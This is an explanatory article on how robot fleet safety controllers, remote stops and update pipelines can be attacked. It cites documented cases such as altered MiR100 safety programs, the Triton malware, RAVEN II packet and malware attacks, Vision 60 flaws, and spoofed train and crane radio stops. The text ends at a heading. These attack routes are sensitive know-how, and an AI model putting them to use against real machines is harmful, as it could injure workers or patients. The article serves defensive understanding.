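# How safety controllers, kill switches and update pipelines expose robot fleets to attack

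## What are the safety, control and update systems of a robot fleet?

A robot fleet is a group of robots that an operator runs through shared servers, software and credentials, such as passwords and cryptographic keys. Warehouses and factories use fleets of mobile robots to carry shelves, pallets and parts. Each robot has a computer that drives it and a separate safety system that stops it before it hits someone. Servers assign work to the robots, collect their data and send them new software. Most of this equipment keeps the robots safe or manageable, but an attacker who gains control of it can use it too. Because the robots share software and credentials, one stolen password or doctored software version may work on all of them. The reach of a compromise is the number of robots it lets an attacker control.

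*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) explains that classical factory robots needed no outside connection, so their designers had little reason to think about security. Newer robots need connections to fleet management services, and often to the cloud, to do their jobs.

### A working day in a warehouse

A warehouse might use forty low, self-driving robots that move under shelves, lift them on pins and carry them to a packing station. The MiR250 Shelf Carrier, from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots, is one such robot.

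The fleet server assigns jobs to robots and directs their traffic. Staff watch and command the whole fleet through an interface called the fleet console. The server and robots may communicate using VDA 5050, an open message standard from the German automotive and machinery associations. Version 3.0.0 was published in March 2026 as VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). An order in this format is a route: a list of points, the stretches between them, and actions to perform on the way, such as picking up a load. The server releases the route in sections. A robot that loses its network connection continues to the end of the released section, so cutting the Wi-Fi does not by itself stop it.

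The fleet server and the robots exchange these orders through a message broker, a server that passes messages along by topic. The fleet server publishes to each robot's order topic, and the robot listens there. The robot publishes its state (position, speed, battery charge, load, faults, and whether a stop is active), which is the fleet's telemetry. According to Shinde (2026), in *VDA 5050 Tutorial*, the standard allows at most 30 seconds between two state messages. Shinde also writes that, with one common default setting, a robot that has dropped off the network can still appear online on the console for up to a minute and a half.

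The broker is an obvious target. The fleet server receives messages from every vehicle through a single subscription, and anyone else the broker allowed to subscribe could do the same. Someone with permission to publish on the order topics could give the robots orders. Shinde therefore advises sites to restrict each vehicle to its own topics and to reserve the fleet-wide subscription for the control system. The standard does not require this. VDA puts cybersecurity measures outside its scope and leaves protocol security to whoever configures the broker.

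A robot's motion computer works out where the robot is, plans its path and drives the motors. A separate computer or circuit, the safety controller, protects people by stopping the robot when a safety sensor or button triggers it. The *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (Mobile Industrial Robots, 2023) describes laser scanners that monitor a "protective field" around the robot, which grows as the robot drives faster. If a worker steps into the field, the safety controller cuts the drive and mechanical brakes engage. The robot restarts by itself once the field has been clear for two seconds. When the robot docks at a charging station, it mutes the protective field, and the safety controller then stops it if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 metres per second.

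When a robot gets stuck, for example between two pallets, a person can steer it out by remote control. *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* (Wagner, Toenning et al.) describes this as a practical fallback for rare cases that the robot cannot handle alone. VDA 5050 has no built-in support for remote driving, so suppliers usually add a separate channel for each type of robot, and each channel is another connection to secure.

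Later a motor reports a fault that nobody on site understands, and a technician at the manufacturer logs in through a remote support tunnel, which connects the manufacturer's network to the deployed robot. Then, at night, while the robot charges, it installs new software from the update pipeline, the chain that builds, signs, distributes and installs updates. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned control, places remote diagnostics, fleet data and over-the-air updates in one cloud layer. The grouping also makes sense from an attacker's side, since many robots share these services.

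### How a robot stops

A person triggers an emergency stop to avert harm, usually by pressing a red button. The safety controller triggers a protective stop automatically when a scanner detects a leg or when a wheel turns too fast. After an emergency stop on the MiR250 Shelf Carrier, someone has to release the button and then press "Resume" on the robot. The robot restarts by itself after a stop for a person in the protective field, but other protective stops, such as one for excessive speed, also require someone to press "Resume".

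IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, instead classifies stops by what happens to the power. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, describes the standard's three categories. A comparison with the warehouse robot shows that a stop's name does not determine its category.

| Category | What happens to the power | Universal Robots uses it for | Mobile Industrial Robots uses it for |
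|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed immediately | Safety limits exceeded, faults | Emergency stop, excessive speed |
| 1 | Removed after a controlled stop | Emergency stop | Person in the protective field |
| 2 | Kept on after a controlled stop; position held | Safeguard (protective) stop | No function listed |

According to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, customers have some choice in how a Doosan arm stops. An emergency stop must end with the motors unpowered, but a protective stop may leave the power on.

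Designers often implement category 0 with safe torque off, a function in the motor drive that cuts the power a motor needs to produce force, though the drive itself can stay connected to its supply. Schneider Electric's *STO*, a help page for the company's drives, adds that the function blocks a restart. Motion Control Tips, a trade publication, explains that safe torque off works in hardware and overrides the software. For the highest safety ratings, it needs two separate input channels so that a fault in one cannot keep the motor powered.

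Safe torque off is not a brake. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the motor as coasting to a standstill, provided that no outside force keeps it moving, which on a ramp gravity would. Mobile Industrial Robots deals with this through spring-applied brakes that need electricity to release. A robot that loses all power therefore stands still with its brakes on. (Its guide describes power switches, called safety contactors, that cut the supply to the motors. Safe torque off achieves a category 0 stop without them.)

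None of this machinery is involved when someone presses "pause" on the fleet console. Under VDA 5050, a pause is an ordinary message to the robot, sent at the underlying protocol's lowest delivery level, "best effort", so it may get lost. According to Shinde, emergency stops and person detection are handled on the vehicle, and VDA 5050 only reports their state. The reported state does, however, distinguish an emergency stop that a person must acknowledge at the robot from a facility-wide one that somebody acknowledges remotely. So some sites do have a remote stop, meaning a stop or disabling command sent over radio or a network, and a remote way to lift it.

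### How the robot checks an update

The night-time update relies on the same cryptography as the rest of the fleet. Suppose the manufacturer has released a new version of the navigation software.

The manufacturer first computes the file's hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is not feasible in practice. The manufacturer then uses its secret signing key to turn the hash into a signature, which it sends with the file. The robot holds the matching public key. It computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, this lets the receiver verify who signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. A thief who takes a robot apart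 and copies the public key cannot use it to produce signatures.

The robot also needs assurance that a public key belongs to the party that claims it. A certificate provides this through a signed statement that binds the key to an identity. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes how organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates. When the robot connects to the update server, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key, and the robot then does the same. This identity check is called authentication.

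The next check is authorisation, which determines whether a sender is allowed to do what it requests. The update server may let robot 17 download navigation software for its own model but not upload a new version for other robots. The message broker needs the same kind of rule, or robot 17 could send orders to robot 18. Cybus, whose industrial data software includes a broker, recommends separate users and roles for vehicles and for the control system, each with only the permissions it needs.

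A valid signature shows where software came from, but not that it is recent or free of flaws. An old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, which is one reason engineers have built signed update frameworks with further checks.

### Accidents and opponents

NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the forty robots, this includes the broker, the console's login page, the support tunnel and the update server. It also includes any ports a passerby can reach. Zhu and colleagues complain that robots too often have exposed network or USB ports, a particular problem for those that move unattended through places with little access control. The laser scanners are also part of the attack surface because they take in light from anywhere.

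Traditionally, safety deals with random faults and unintended hazards, and security with deliberate adversaries, according to Feng and colleagues. But both kinds of problem can have the same consequences. An attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same error in a scanner, and either may cause the robot to hit someone.

Safety engineers estimate how often equipment fails. For the MiR250 Shelf Carrier, Mobile Industrial Robots gives the emergency stop a probability of dangerous failure of 5.93 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 17 million hours. For person detection, the figure is 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 1.4 million hours. If the forty robots each run twenty hours a day, the fleet should have a dangerous fault in person detection roughly once in five years and one in the emergency stop once in almost sixty. Most of those faults would presumably hurt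 nobody, since a person would have to be in the way when they happened.

These numbers cover only faults that arise by chance in a robot whose configuration nobody has changed. The company warns in a footnote that its figures for person detection no longer apply once someone modifies the scanners' configuration file. An attacker might modify that file on all forty robots in one night. Redundancy has a similar limit. Universal Robots builds its safety functions with two independent channels that monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable them. This protects well against a broken wire, but much less well against someone who can change the settings that both channels follow.

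Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that safety regulations did not yet require any security measures. ISO 10218-1:2025, the new edition of the safety standard for industrial robots, now requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats and to add protections wherever a threat could create a safety risk. Universal Robots calls it the first robot safety standard to do so. The edition applies to newly sold products, and the company is aiming for certification by January 2027, so many working robots will predate the rule for years to come. Manufacturers often still document safety and cybersecurity separately. For example, Mobile Industrial Robots' list of manuals, *MiR250 HW 2.0 SW 2.x*, has one guide for risk assessment and another for cybersecurity.

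### Three ways to turn protection into a weapon

Attackers can enter a robot through the systems meant to protect it. Support tunnels and update pipelines are useful because they reach deep into the robot, which also makes them useful to an intruder. Safety controllers also have a maintenance interface that engineers use to load programs. Zhu and colleagues describe a demonstration on the MiR100, an older robot from Mobile Industrial Robots, in which the safety controller was reachable over the robot's own Wi-Fi and default passwords were still in place. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

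The same demonstration ended in a missed stop, where a robot fails to stop when it should. With an altered safety program, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same access would have let an attacker disable the emergency stop. A missed stop is the most dangerous outcome for people nearby, and the fault can stay hidden because a robot with a disabled safety function drives normally until someone steps in front of it.

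An attacker can also cause a false stop, which is a stop that occurs when none was needed. Safety engineers generally treat standing still as the safe state, so they design robots to stop whenever it might be unsafe to keep moving. An attacker can therefore trigger a stop with little effort by creating a phantom obstacle, simulating a fault or forging a stop command. A false stop is a nuisance when it affects one robot, but forty robots halting in the aisles at once can close the warehouse. How long the disruption lasts depends heavily on the reset rules. After a protective stop that clears itself, the robots are moving again in seconds, while after an emergency stop someone may have to walk to each of the forty and press a button.

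Defences against false stops can conflict with defences against missed stops. An attacker can easily stop a robot that accepts stop commands from anyone. A robot that first checks the sender's certificate will reject forged commands, but it will also reject a real command from a supervisor whose certificate has expired.

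## How can a safety controller be disabled or misled?

A safety controller's program determines when it stops the robot, so an attacker who replaces the program can decide whether the robot stops. An attacker who cannot access the program may still bypass the controller, either by changing motor commands after the safety checks or by misleading operators about what the robot is doing.

### Why safety controllers became reachable

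Safety circuits used to consist mostly of relays wired to buttons and door switches, and changing one meant rewiring it. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) described a gradual shift from this hardwired logic to software. Software is attractive partly because it is easier to change. Of the 20 robotics experts who answered the paper's survey, 60% said they had to customise their robots' safety measures. An engineer can do that from a laptop if the safety controller accepts new programs over a network.

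The robot's motion computer needs to know from the safety controller whether a stop is active, and technicians want its fault codes. The simplest way to provide this data is to put the safety controller on the robot's internal network, where one connection may serve for both diagnosis and programming. The Triconex safety controllers that attackers targeted at a petrochemical plant in 2017 combined the two in this way. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the protocol that retrieves a Triconex controller's status can also read, write, start and halt its programs, and it required no authentication.

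### Changing the safety program

*Case study* (Taurer, Breiling and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack on the MiR100 outlined in the previous section, which required no sophisticated technique. Nothing separated the robot's Wi-Fi hotspot from its internal network, so anyone who knew the hotspot's default password could reach the safety controller, made by the sensor company SICK. With a second default password, an attacker could copy the safety program from the controller, change it to ignore the laser scanners, and load it back.

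The change was hard to notice because the scanners serve both the safety controller, which uses them to decide when to cut the motors' power, and the motion computer, which uses them to navigate. According to *CVE-2020-10276*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), navigation and everything else that depends on the scanner keep working. A test in which someone deliberately blocks the protective field should expose the altered program, but only if the site runs such tests often.

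The manufacturer fixed the problem for new robots. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021), every robot shipped since June 2020 has its own safety controller password, which the customer receives on a printed sheet. Owners of older robots have to change the password themselves. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and calls it especially critical when combined with the Wi-Fi weakness.

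A US government advisory from October 2021, CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, lists the safety controller's password among ten flaws. Another flaw let an attacker take control of the robot through programming interfaces that were open on both its wired and wireless networks. The remedy for most of the flaws was newer software, but the manufacturer's remedy for the safety controller is a new password, so an owner who only installed the update may still be exposed. CISA exempts the Shelf Carrier, while the advisory from Mobile Industrial Robots lists all its robots as affected.

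Idaho State University's *Vulnerabilities Leave Automated Mobile Robots Susceptible to Attack* reports that the company had made more than 5,000 robots, used in factories, logistics centres and hospitals in over 60 countries. Neither advisory gives the number that left the factory before June 2020, or the number of owners who have since changed the password. An attack could also reach fewer robots than that total suggests, because a default password printed in a manual works on every robot that still has it, but only if the attacker is within Wi-Fi range or already on the robot's network. Getting within range is not much of an obstacle in a warehouse, since all forty robots will eventually drive past the same spot.

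Before the MiR100 case, the security company IOActive (2017) found a similar weakness in Universal Robots' arms. It combined six vulnerabilities to change safety limits and disable emergency buttons remotely.

These were demonstrations by researchers. The best-known real attack on safety controllers, Triton, hit a refining and petrochemical complex rather than robots. In 2017, it targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers at Petro Rabigh in Saudi Arabia, which shut down equipment before it becomes dangerous. The attackers moved from the office network to an engineer's computer and from there to the safety controller, a route that also exists in many robot fleets.

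Idaho National Laboratory reconstructs the attack from public reports. The attackers got into the office network by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall. They stole administrator passwords and, around 29 May, reached the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers. On 2 June an early version of their malware caused a fault in one controller, which shut the refinery down for a week. Schneider Electric's engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted while the attackers were still in the network.

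The attackers had two more months before six controllers shut the plant down again on 4 August, this time for ten days, which cost about $938,000 in lost revenue. Each controller runs its program on several redundant processors, and investigators found that a check comparing the code between them had failed. The June shutdown was an accident, and the August one probably was too, since an attacker who wants the controllers to miss a real emergency gains little from shutting the plant down when there isn't one.

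Nobody was hurt, but analysts at the security company Dragos believe the way the attackers targeted the controllers could have led to major damage and deaths. E&E News reports that investigators took the access to the safety system as a sign that the attackers had also breached the plant's control system. An attacker with access to both systems could create a dangerous condition and remove the protection against it. The equivalent in a warehouse would be an attacker who can steer the robots and has already altered their safety programs.

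While the malware was loading, alarms at the plant showed that the safety controllers were in programming mode. Operators dismissed them because procedure required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. Idaho National Laboratory counts 14 signs that staff had a good chance of noticing in the 90 days before the August shutdown. Robot operators could easily make the same mistake. An intruder's failed attempt to load a program might look just like a robot stopping for no visible reason, and the natural response to that is to clean the scanner and press "Resume".

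### Getting past a working safety controller

An attacker may not need to tamper with the safety controller. Quarta and colleagues tested an ABB robot arm, the IRB140, in a laboratory. Its safety board consists mostly of relays and simple circuits, and users cannot reprogram it. The emergency stop and a deadman switch are wired to the board. The operator has to keep the deadman switch pressed for the arm to move in manual mode.

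The team took over the computers around the board without attacking the board itself. Starting with network access but no valid user account, they gained control of the main computer and then of the teach pendant, the handheld screen from which an operator drives the arm. The pendant did not check its software for a valid signature, so the researchers were able to alter the software to show manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. Someone who believed the display might walk up to an arm that the attacker could start at any moment.

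On a caged robot, a switch on the cage door should still stop the arm. ABB's YuMi works beside people without a cage, and its operators change between manual and automatic mode in software. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its code that an attacker could change the mode without involving the operator.

The researchers also halved one setting in the control of the IRB140's first joint. This shifted the arm's path by less than 2 millimetres, which can be enough to ruin a workpiece. For a third attack, they prepared settings meant to drive the joints beyond their mechanical limits, but did not run them on an expensive robot. Instead, a technician who normally operates the arm reviewed the settings and judged that they would be destructive. ABB patched or mitigated all the reported flaws.

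In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) used malware to alter motor commands in the RAVEN II, an open research platform for robotic surgery, after its control software had checked them for safety. They assumed that an attacker had already broken into the control computer, and installed the malware there. Every millisecond, the control software calculates motor commands, compares them with safety limits and sends them to an interface board. The board does not verify that the commands it receives are the ones the software checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

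The RAVEN II also has a separate safety controller, which stops the robot if it no longer receives a regular signal, called a heartbeat, from the control software. The software withholds the heartbeat when it finds an unsafe command. In this attack it kept sending the heartbeat, because the commands became unsafe only after it had approved them. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) had already identified the underlying weakness. The original specification called for the safety controller to receive feedback from the motors and brakes, but the robot as built lacked it, so the controller could not independently check what the arm was doing.

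In the experiments, the arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and in a few cases the jump broke the robot's cables. The robot went into emergency stop only after it had moved. An intruder could also keep surgeons from using the robot by repeating the attack at every start. Small errors that lasted 64 milliseconds or less had no effect because the robot's normal position control corrected them.

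As a defence, Alemzadeh and colleagues built a mathematical model of the arm that predicts what each command will do before the motors receive it. They compared it with the robot's existing checks in about 3,300 simulated runs and repeated representative attacks on the real robot.

| What the attacker changed | Detector | Unsafe cases detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
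| Surgeon's inputs | Predictive model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Motor commands | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |
| Motor commands | Predictive model | 99.8% | 11.8% |

The model missed almost none of the altered motor commands, and it can act before the arm moves. But it also raised more than twice as many false alarms when checking for them, so its overall accuracy was only slightly better (92.0% against 90.7%). Each false alarm would wrongly stop the arm in the middle of an operation.

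Checking commands also does not help against an attacker who falsifies the measurements coming back from the robot. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) added false joint positions to recordings from the same type of robot. Their detector could distinguish a sudden false jump from normal data once the jump reached 0.14 millimetres at the instrument's tip. When they spread the change over about a quarter of a second, it had to reach 1.3 millimetres to be distinguishable, which is more than the 1 millimetre they treat as clinically acceptable.

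Those figures describe how well the detector ranks tampered data above clean data. An alarm also needs a threshold, and when it was strict enough to keep false alarms rare, the detector could not reliably catch any of the false measurements. The detector makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. A second test used an external sensor to look for slow drift over several hours, and could detect drift as small as 0.65 millimetres. An attacker could evade it by knowing, to within about 10%, how two of the robot's measurements normally relate, and Zhang and colleagues note that a public dataset is enough to work out this relationship. Warehouse robots tolerate much larger errors than surgical ones, which may make dangerous tampering easier to spot, but these experiments did not test that.

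### Why failure rates do not cover attacks

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Performance level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The MiR250 Shelf Carrier's person detection falls within this range.

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year runs 4 million hours in total, so it would have between 0.4 and 4 dangerous failures a year. If each robot fails independently, two would fail within the same hour only about once in 500 years, even at four failures a year. A site can plan for such scattered failures with regular tests and repairs, since almost all its robots are sound at any given time.

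An attacker who has the password for all 1,000 controllers can disable them together, and can choose to do it during the busiest shift. The failure rate does not make this less likely, because engineers derive it from how components wear out and how the circuit copes with a broken part. A maliciously altered program can run perfectly on healthy hardware, so the controllers' self-tests, which look for faults, may find none. At Petro Rabigh a check of this kind did expose the attackers, but apparently because their code was faulty, and better malware might have passed it.

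Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone disabling the whole fleet is 1% a year. That averages ten disabled robots a year, more than the worst rate level d allows. Nobody can measure this chance on a test bench, because it depends on who wants to attack the site and whether anyone has changed the default passwords. It can also rise suddenly when a researcher publishes a flaw. Quarta and colleagues found in 2017 that robot safety standards left adversaries out of their risk assessments. ISO 10218-1 now requires a separate threat assessment, and a good failure rate does not replace it.

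### How well the defences hold

A physical key switch is the simplest protection against remote reprogramming. With the key in the "run" position, a well-designed controller rejects new programs whatever password the sender has. Triconex controllers have such a switch, but those at Petro Rabigh had been left in programming mode, which the malware confirmed before loading anything. If someone has to spend five minutes turning a key at each of 1,000 robots, one update to the safety program takes 83 hours of work, which operators can avoid by leaving the keys in programming mode. Turning the key back to "run" may also not remove malicious code that is already running.

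Network separation inside the robot would have blocked the attack on the MiR100, even with the safety controller's default password in place. A firewall around the warehouse network would not have helped, because the attacker could connect to the robot's own hotspot. CISA recommends putting robots behind firewalls, isolated from the business network, and using a virtual private network (an encrypted connection) for remote access. It adds that such a connection is only as secure as the devices at its ends. Petro Rabigh had a firewall between its office and plant networks, but the attackers came through the plant's virtual private network and a badly configured buffer zone. Separation still makes an intruder take more steps and gives defenders more chances to notice, but every link that engineers keep open for maintenance weakens it.

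Unique passwords, such as those on newer robots from Mobile Industrial Robots, stop an attacker who has only read the manual. A controller that checks a signature on each program also rejects altered programs from someone who has the password. Quarta and colleagues propose that manufacturers sign the robot's basic software and that each customer sign its own programs with a certificate that works only on that customer's robots. They also want signatures on the configuration files that hold safety settings. Signing would have stopped their altered pendant software. It would do less against attackers who control an engineer's workstation, as those at Petro Rabigh did, if the signing key were on that workstation or if staff could use it from there.

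Signatures also don't protect commands from being changed after the check. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend placing the last check as close to the motors as possible, so that an attacker has to compromise hardware, which is harder to reach than the control software. On the RAVEN II, the check would go on the interface board, but the board's small processor may be too slow for their predictive model, so they suggest a separate trusted module instead.

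A new safety program cannot disable an emergency stop button that cuts the motors' power through its own circuit. On the MiR100, the attacker could disable both the button and the scanners through the same controller. A stop sent over radio or Wi-Fi also lacks the protection of independent wiring, and even hard-wired stops have limits, which a later section examines. A button also works only if somebody presses it in time, and Quarta and colleagues warn that an operator misled by a false display will react too slowly to a sudden movement. Person detection is harder to wire independently because a mobile robot's protective field changes as it drives, so some programmable device has to work out which field applies.

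## Who else can trigger a remote stop, and who can cancel it?

Anyone on the warehouse floor can press the red button on a robot without logging in, because someone about to be crushed has no time to do so. The button is also hard to abuse, since a vandal has to walk up to the robots one by one in front of colleagues. But if a remote stop doesn't require authentication, any stranger within radio range or on the network can use it, possibly on every robot at once. Requiring authentication, however, may prevent a worker without an account from stopping a robot that endangers a colleague.

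Sites can partly address this problem by treating stopping and restarting as separate permissions. A mistaken stop usually causes a delay, but a mistaken restart can set a machine moving while someone's arm is inside it. A site could therefore let everyone stop a robot but let only trained staff standing beside it restart it.

The same remote can often both trigger and cancel a stop. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot whose radio remote both cuts the power and restores it. The developers switched the stop on and off a thousand times in each of five settings, including one through a building wall, and measured how long the power took to return. The remote worked reliably in all five. The robot also cuts its own power if it receives no signal for 300 milliseconds. Restoring power from a distance makes sense for a robot that may be out of reach in a collapsed building, but it means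 that anyone able to imitate the remote could cancel a stop as well as trigger one.

### Stopping a surgical robot with one packet

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) attacked the RAVEN II using only a connection to its network, whereas the attack in the previous section required malware on the robot's control computer. The surgeon's console sends the robot a stream of small messages, called packets, that tell the arms how to move. The team connected the console and the robot through a network hub and plugged a third computer into the same hub, which let them read the traffic and add their own packets.

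The robot's software emergency stop protects the patient, the staff and the robot from mistakes. It halts the whole system if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden region. But the robot accepted valid packets from any sender, and the researchers stopped it with a single packet that commanded too large a movement. When they kept sending such packets, the safety check kept stopping the robot, as designed, so nobody could reset it and an operation would have been impossible.

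The RAVEN II was a research platform at 12 universities, and no patient was involved. In the wider experiments, twenty students used it to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons.

Bonaci and colleagues call the missing check on the sender an oversight that is easy to fix. They recommend that any robot operated over a public network at least authenticate every packet. When they encrypted the traffic on an ordinary computer, memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes and processor use did not noticeably increase. They also propose a monitor that raises an alarm when two streams of commands arrive at once. They leave open how to keep the benefits of an emergency stop without making it useful to attackers.

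Authentication works well here because the false stop came through the surgeon's own channel, which nobody else has any reason to use. A nurse beside the patient can have a wired stop button instead. Authentication is harder when a remote stop is meant for people the system does not know in advance.

The same attack could have a commercial motive. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, imagines a rival manufacturer attacking a software emergency stop to interrupt a competitor's whole production. Shah asks for tamper-resistant logs, so that investigators can trace a stop to whoever caused it. Without them, a company might spend days looking for a technical fault.

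### A walking robot with open controls

The Vision 60 is Ghost Robotics' four-legged robot for difficult terrain. An operator uses a tablet to control it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has published two sets of flaws in the robot, both under the title *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, the first in October 2025 and the second in July 2026.

| Published | Missing protection | What an attacker could do | Severity (of 10) |
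|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No encryption or authentication of control messages | Pose as the operator's tablet and take full control | 9.2 |
| October 2025 | No authentication on the robot's network and USB ports | Join the robot's internal network and monitor its data | 8.7 |
| October 2025 | Wi-Fi and login credentials stored in the app | Connect to the robot and take full control | 7.0 |
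| July 2026 | No login for the administration interface | Watch the cameras, move the robot, and use its play, pause, stop and emergency stop commands | 8.7 |
| July 2026 | No proper check on additional sessions | Watch video and partly interact with the robot beside the operator, unnoticed | 7.7 |
| July 2026 | No cryptographic check on who sent a message or whether it was altered | Disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control | 8.7 |

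The first of the July flaws allowed both the emergency stop and the steering to be used without logging in. Letting anyone stop the robot might be defensible by itself, since a bystander who sees it walking towards a child ought to be able to halt it, but letting anyone steer it is not. INCIBE does not specify whether the "play" command also lifts an emergency stop. If it does, a stranger on the robot's Wi-Fi could also cancel the operator's stop.

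The last flaw may be the worst for people near the robot. An attacker who locks out the operator may also be driving the robot, and the operator presumably cannot stop it from the tablet.

All three July flaws require access to the robot's own network. Attackers may get that access easily if the newer app still contains Wi-Fi credentials, as the older one did. The most severe October flaw could be exploited from farther away, because the operator can connect to the robot over the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi.

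Neither INCIBE advisory gave a solution. In late August 2026, INCIBE's official record of the missing login still listed none and reported no known exploitation. The record's link labelled "patch" leads back to the July advisory. The entry for the operator lockout gave no solution either. Until there is a fix, owners can limit who gets onto the robot's network, but they should not rely on the tablet as their only way to stop the robot.

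### Trains and cranes

Researchers reported the flaws in the RAVEN II and the Vision 60, but on Polish railways attackers have stopped trains using radio-stop, a radio signal that makes trains apply their emergency brakes. According to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023), the signal has no encryption, requires no authentication, and follows publicly available instructions.

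On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody broadcast the stop signal in north-west Poland and delayed more than 20 trains. More false signals followed that weekend. PAP's *No indication of Russian role in train interference says security official* puts the total at nearly 100 trains halted or delayed. Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer, and prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that Sunday morning. TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages* (2023) reports another incident after both men were in custody.

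Railway staff also heard the Russian anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios, which led to suspicions of sabotage. A senior security official told reporters that there was no evidence of Russian involvement. The Polish security site Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks and rejected the word "cyberattack", since nobody had broken into anything. That description is fair, because the system responded to the pranksters' signal as it would have to one from a railway worker who had seen a car on the tracks.

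The disruption was short because strangers could stop the trains but could not control when they left again. According to Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, the dispatcher and the driver check with each other whether the signal came from their area, and if it did not, the train continues within minutes. In Radio Kraków's *Nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, the head of the track operator PKP PLK said that passenger trains were delayed by between tens of seconds and somewhat over ten minutes, and that radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events. The railway had long tolerated the abuse. A representative of Polish security officers, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, said there were usually several hundred cases a year.

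This is probably the best real example of an open stop with a controlled restart, but it depends on having a trained driver in every cab. Besides causing delays, hundreds of false signals a year might make crews slower to believe a real one. The track operator maintained that the stops did not endanger anyone, but Poland's Internal Security Agency wrote of a risk of a large-scale transport disaster in a later case. In April 2025, it announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław since March 2024 (ABW, 2025).

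After the 2023 incidents, PKP PLK decided to speed up the switch from analogue to digital radios. The switch would cost about 200 million złoty, most of it paid by the train companies, which at one point still had 42% of their devices to replace. In the Wrocław case, the old signal still worked more than a year and a half after the first arrests.

In the United States, freight trains carry a device on the last car that exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-1727, in how the protocol checks those messages. It relies on a checksum, a number calculated from the message that reveals transmission errors. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid checksum, so it doesn't show who sent the message. An attacker within radio range could therefore stop a train suddenly,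 or overwhelm the brakes and make them fail.

CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw when it last updated the advisory in September 2025. The weakness is in the shared protocol, so it affects devices from several manufacturers, including Siemens, and fixing it requires replacing equipment. The Association of American Railroads is working on a new protocol and new devices. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years.

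Industrial cranes come closer to robot fleets, since operators often control them by radio from the ground. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro examined remote controls from seven manufacturers and found that those from all seven accepted recorded commands when played back (Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019, *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*). Garage door remotes tend to be safer because their codes change with each use. The team demonstrated the attacks on full-sized cranes at working sites, with the sites' permission.

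None of the manufacturers gave the emergency stop signal any special protection. An attacker could repeat it to keep a crane switched off indefinitely, and a maintenance crew might mistake the attack for a broken receiver. More seriously, in every on-site test the researchers could switch the machine back on after the operator had pressed the emergency stop.

The stop itself was solidly built, with two safety relays that interrupt the power when the receiver gets the signal. But the restart command was also an ordinary radio message. Some remotes require a passcode or a physical key before they transmit it, which stops an unauthorised person who picks up the remote from restarting the machine. In the models that Andersson and colleagues assessed, the receiver had no way to verify that anyone had entered the passcode, so an attacker with another transmitter could skip that step.

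They also found that one manufacturer's receivers, in a particular configuration, let an attacker register a new remote. The receiver then ignored the operator's commands until someone paired the original remote again. As with the Vision 60, the operator could be left without a working stop button.

Manufacturers were slow to fix the vulnerabilities. ENR's *Study Finds Cranes Vulnerable to Hacking* reports that few had acted after the researchers published their findings. TrendAI's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers* says one vendor had released fixed software by November 2020. Installing it usually means climbing to the receiver, opening its housing and connecting a cable. Some vulnerable remotes are probably still in use, since the researchers found remotes that had been in service for more than 15 years.

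### The cost of a mass false stop

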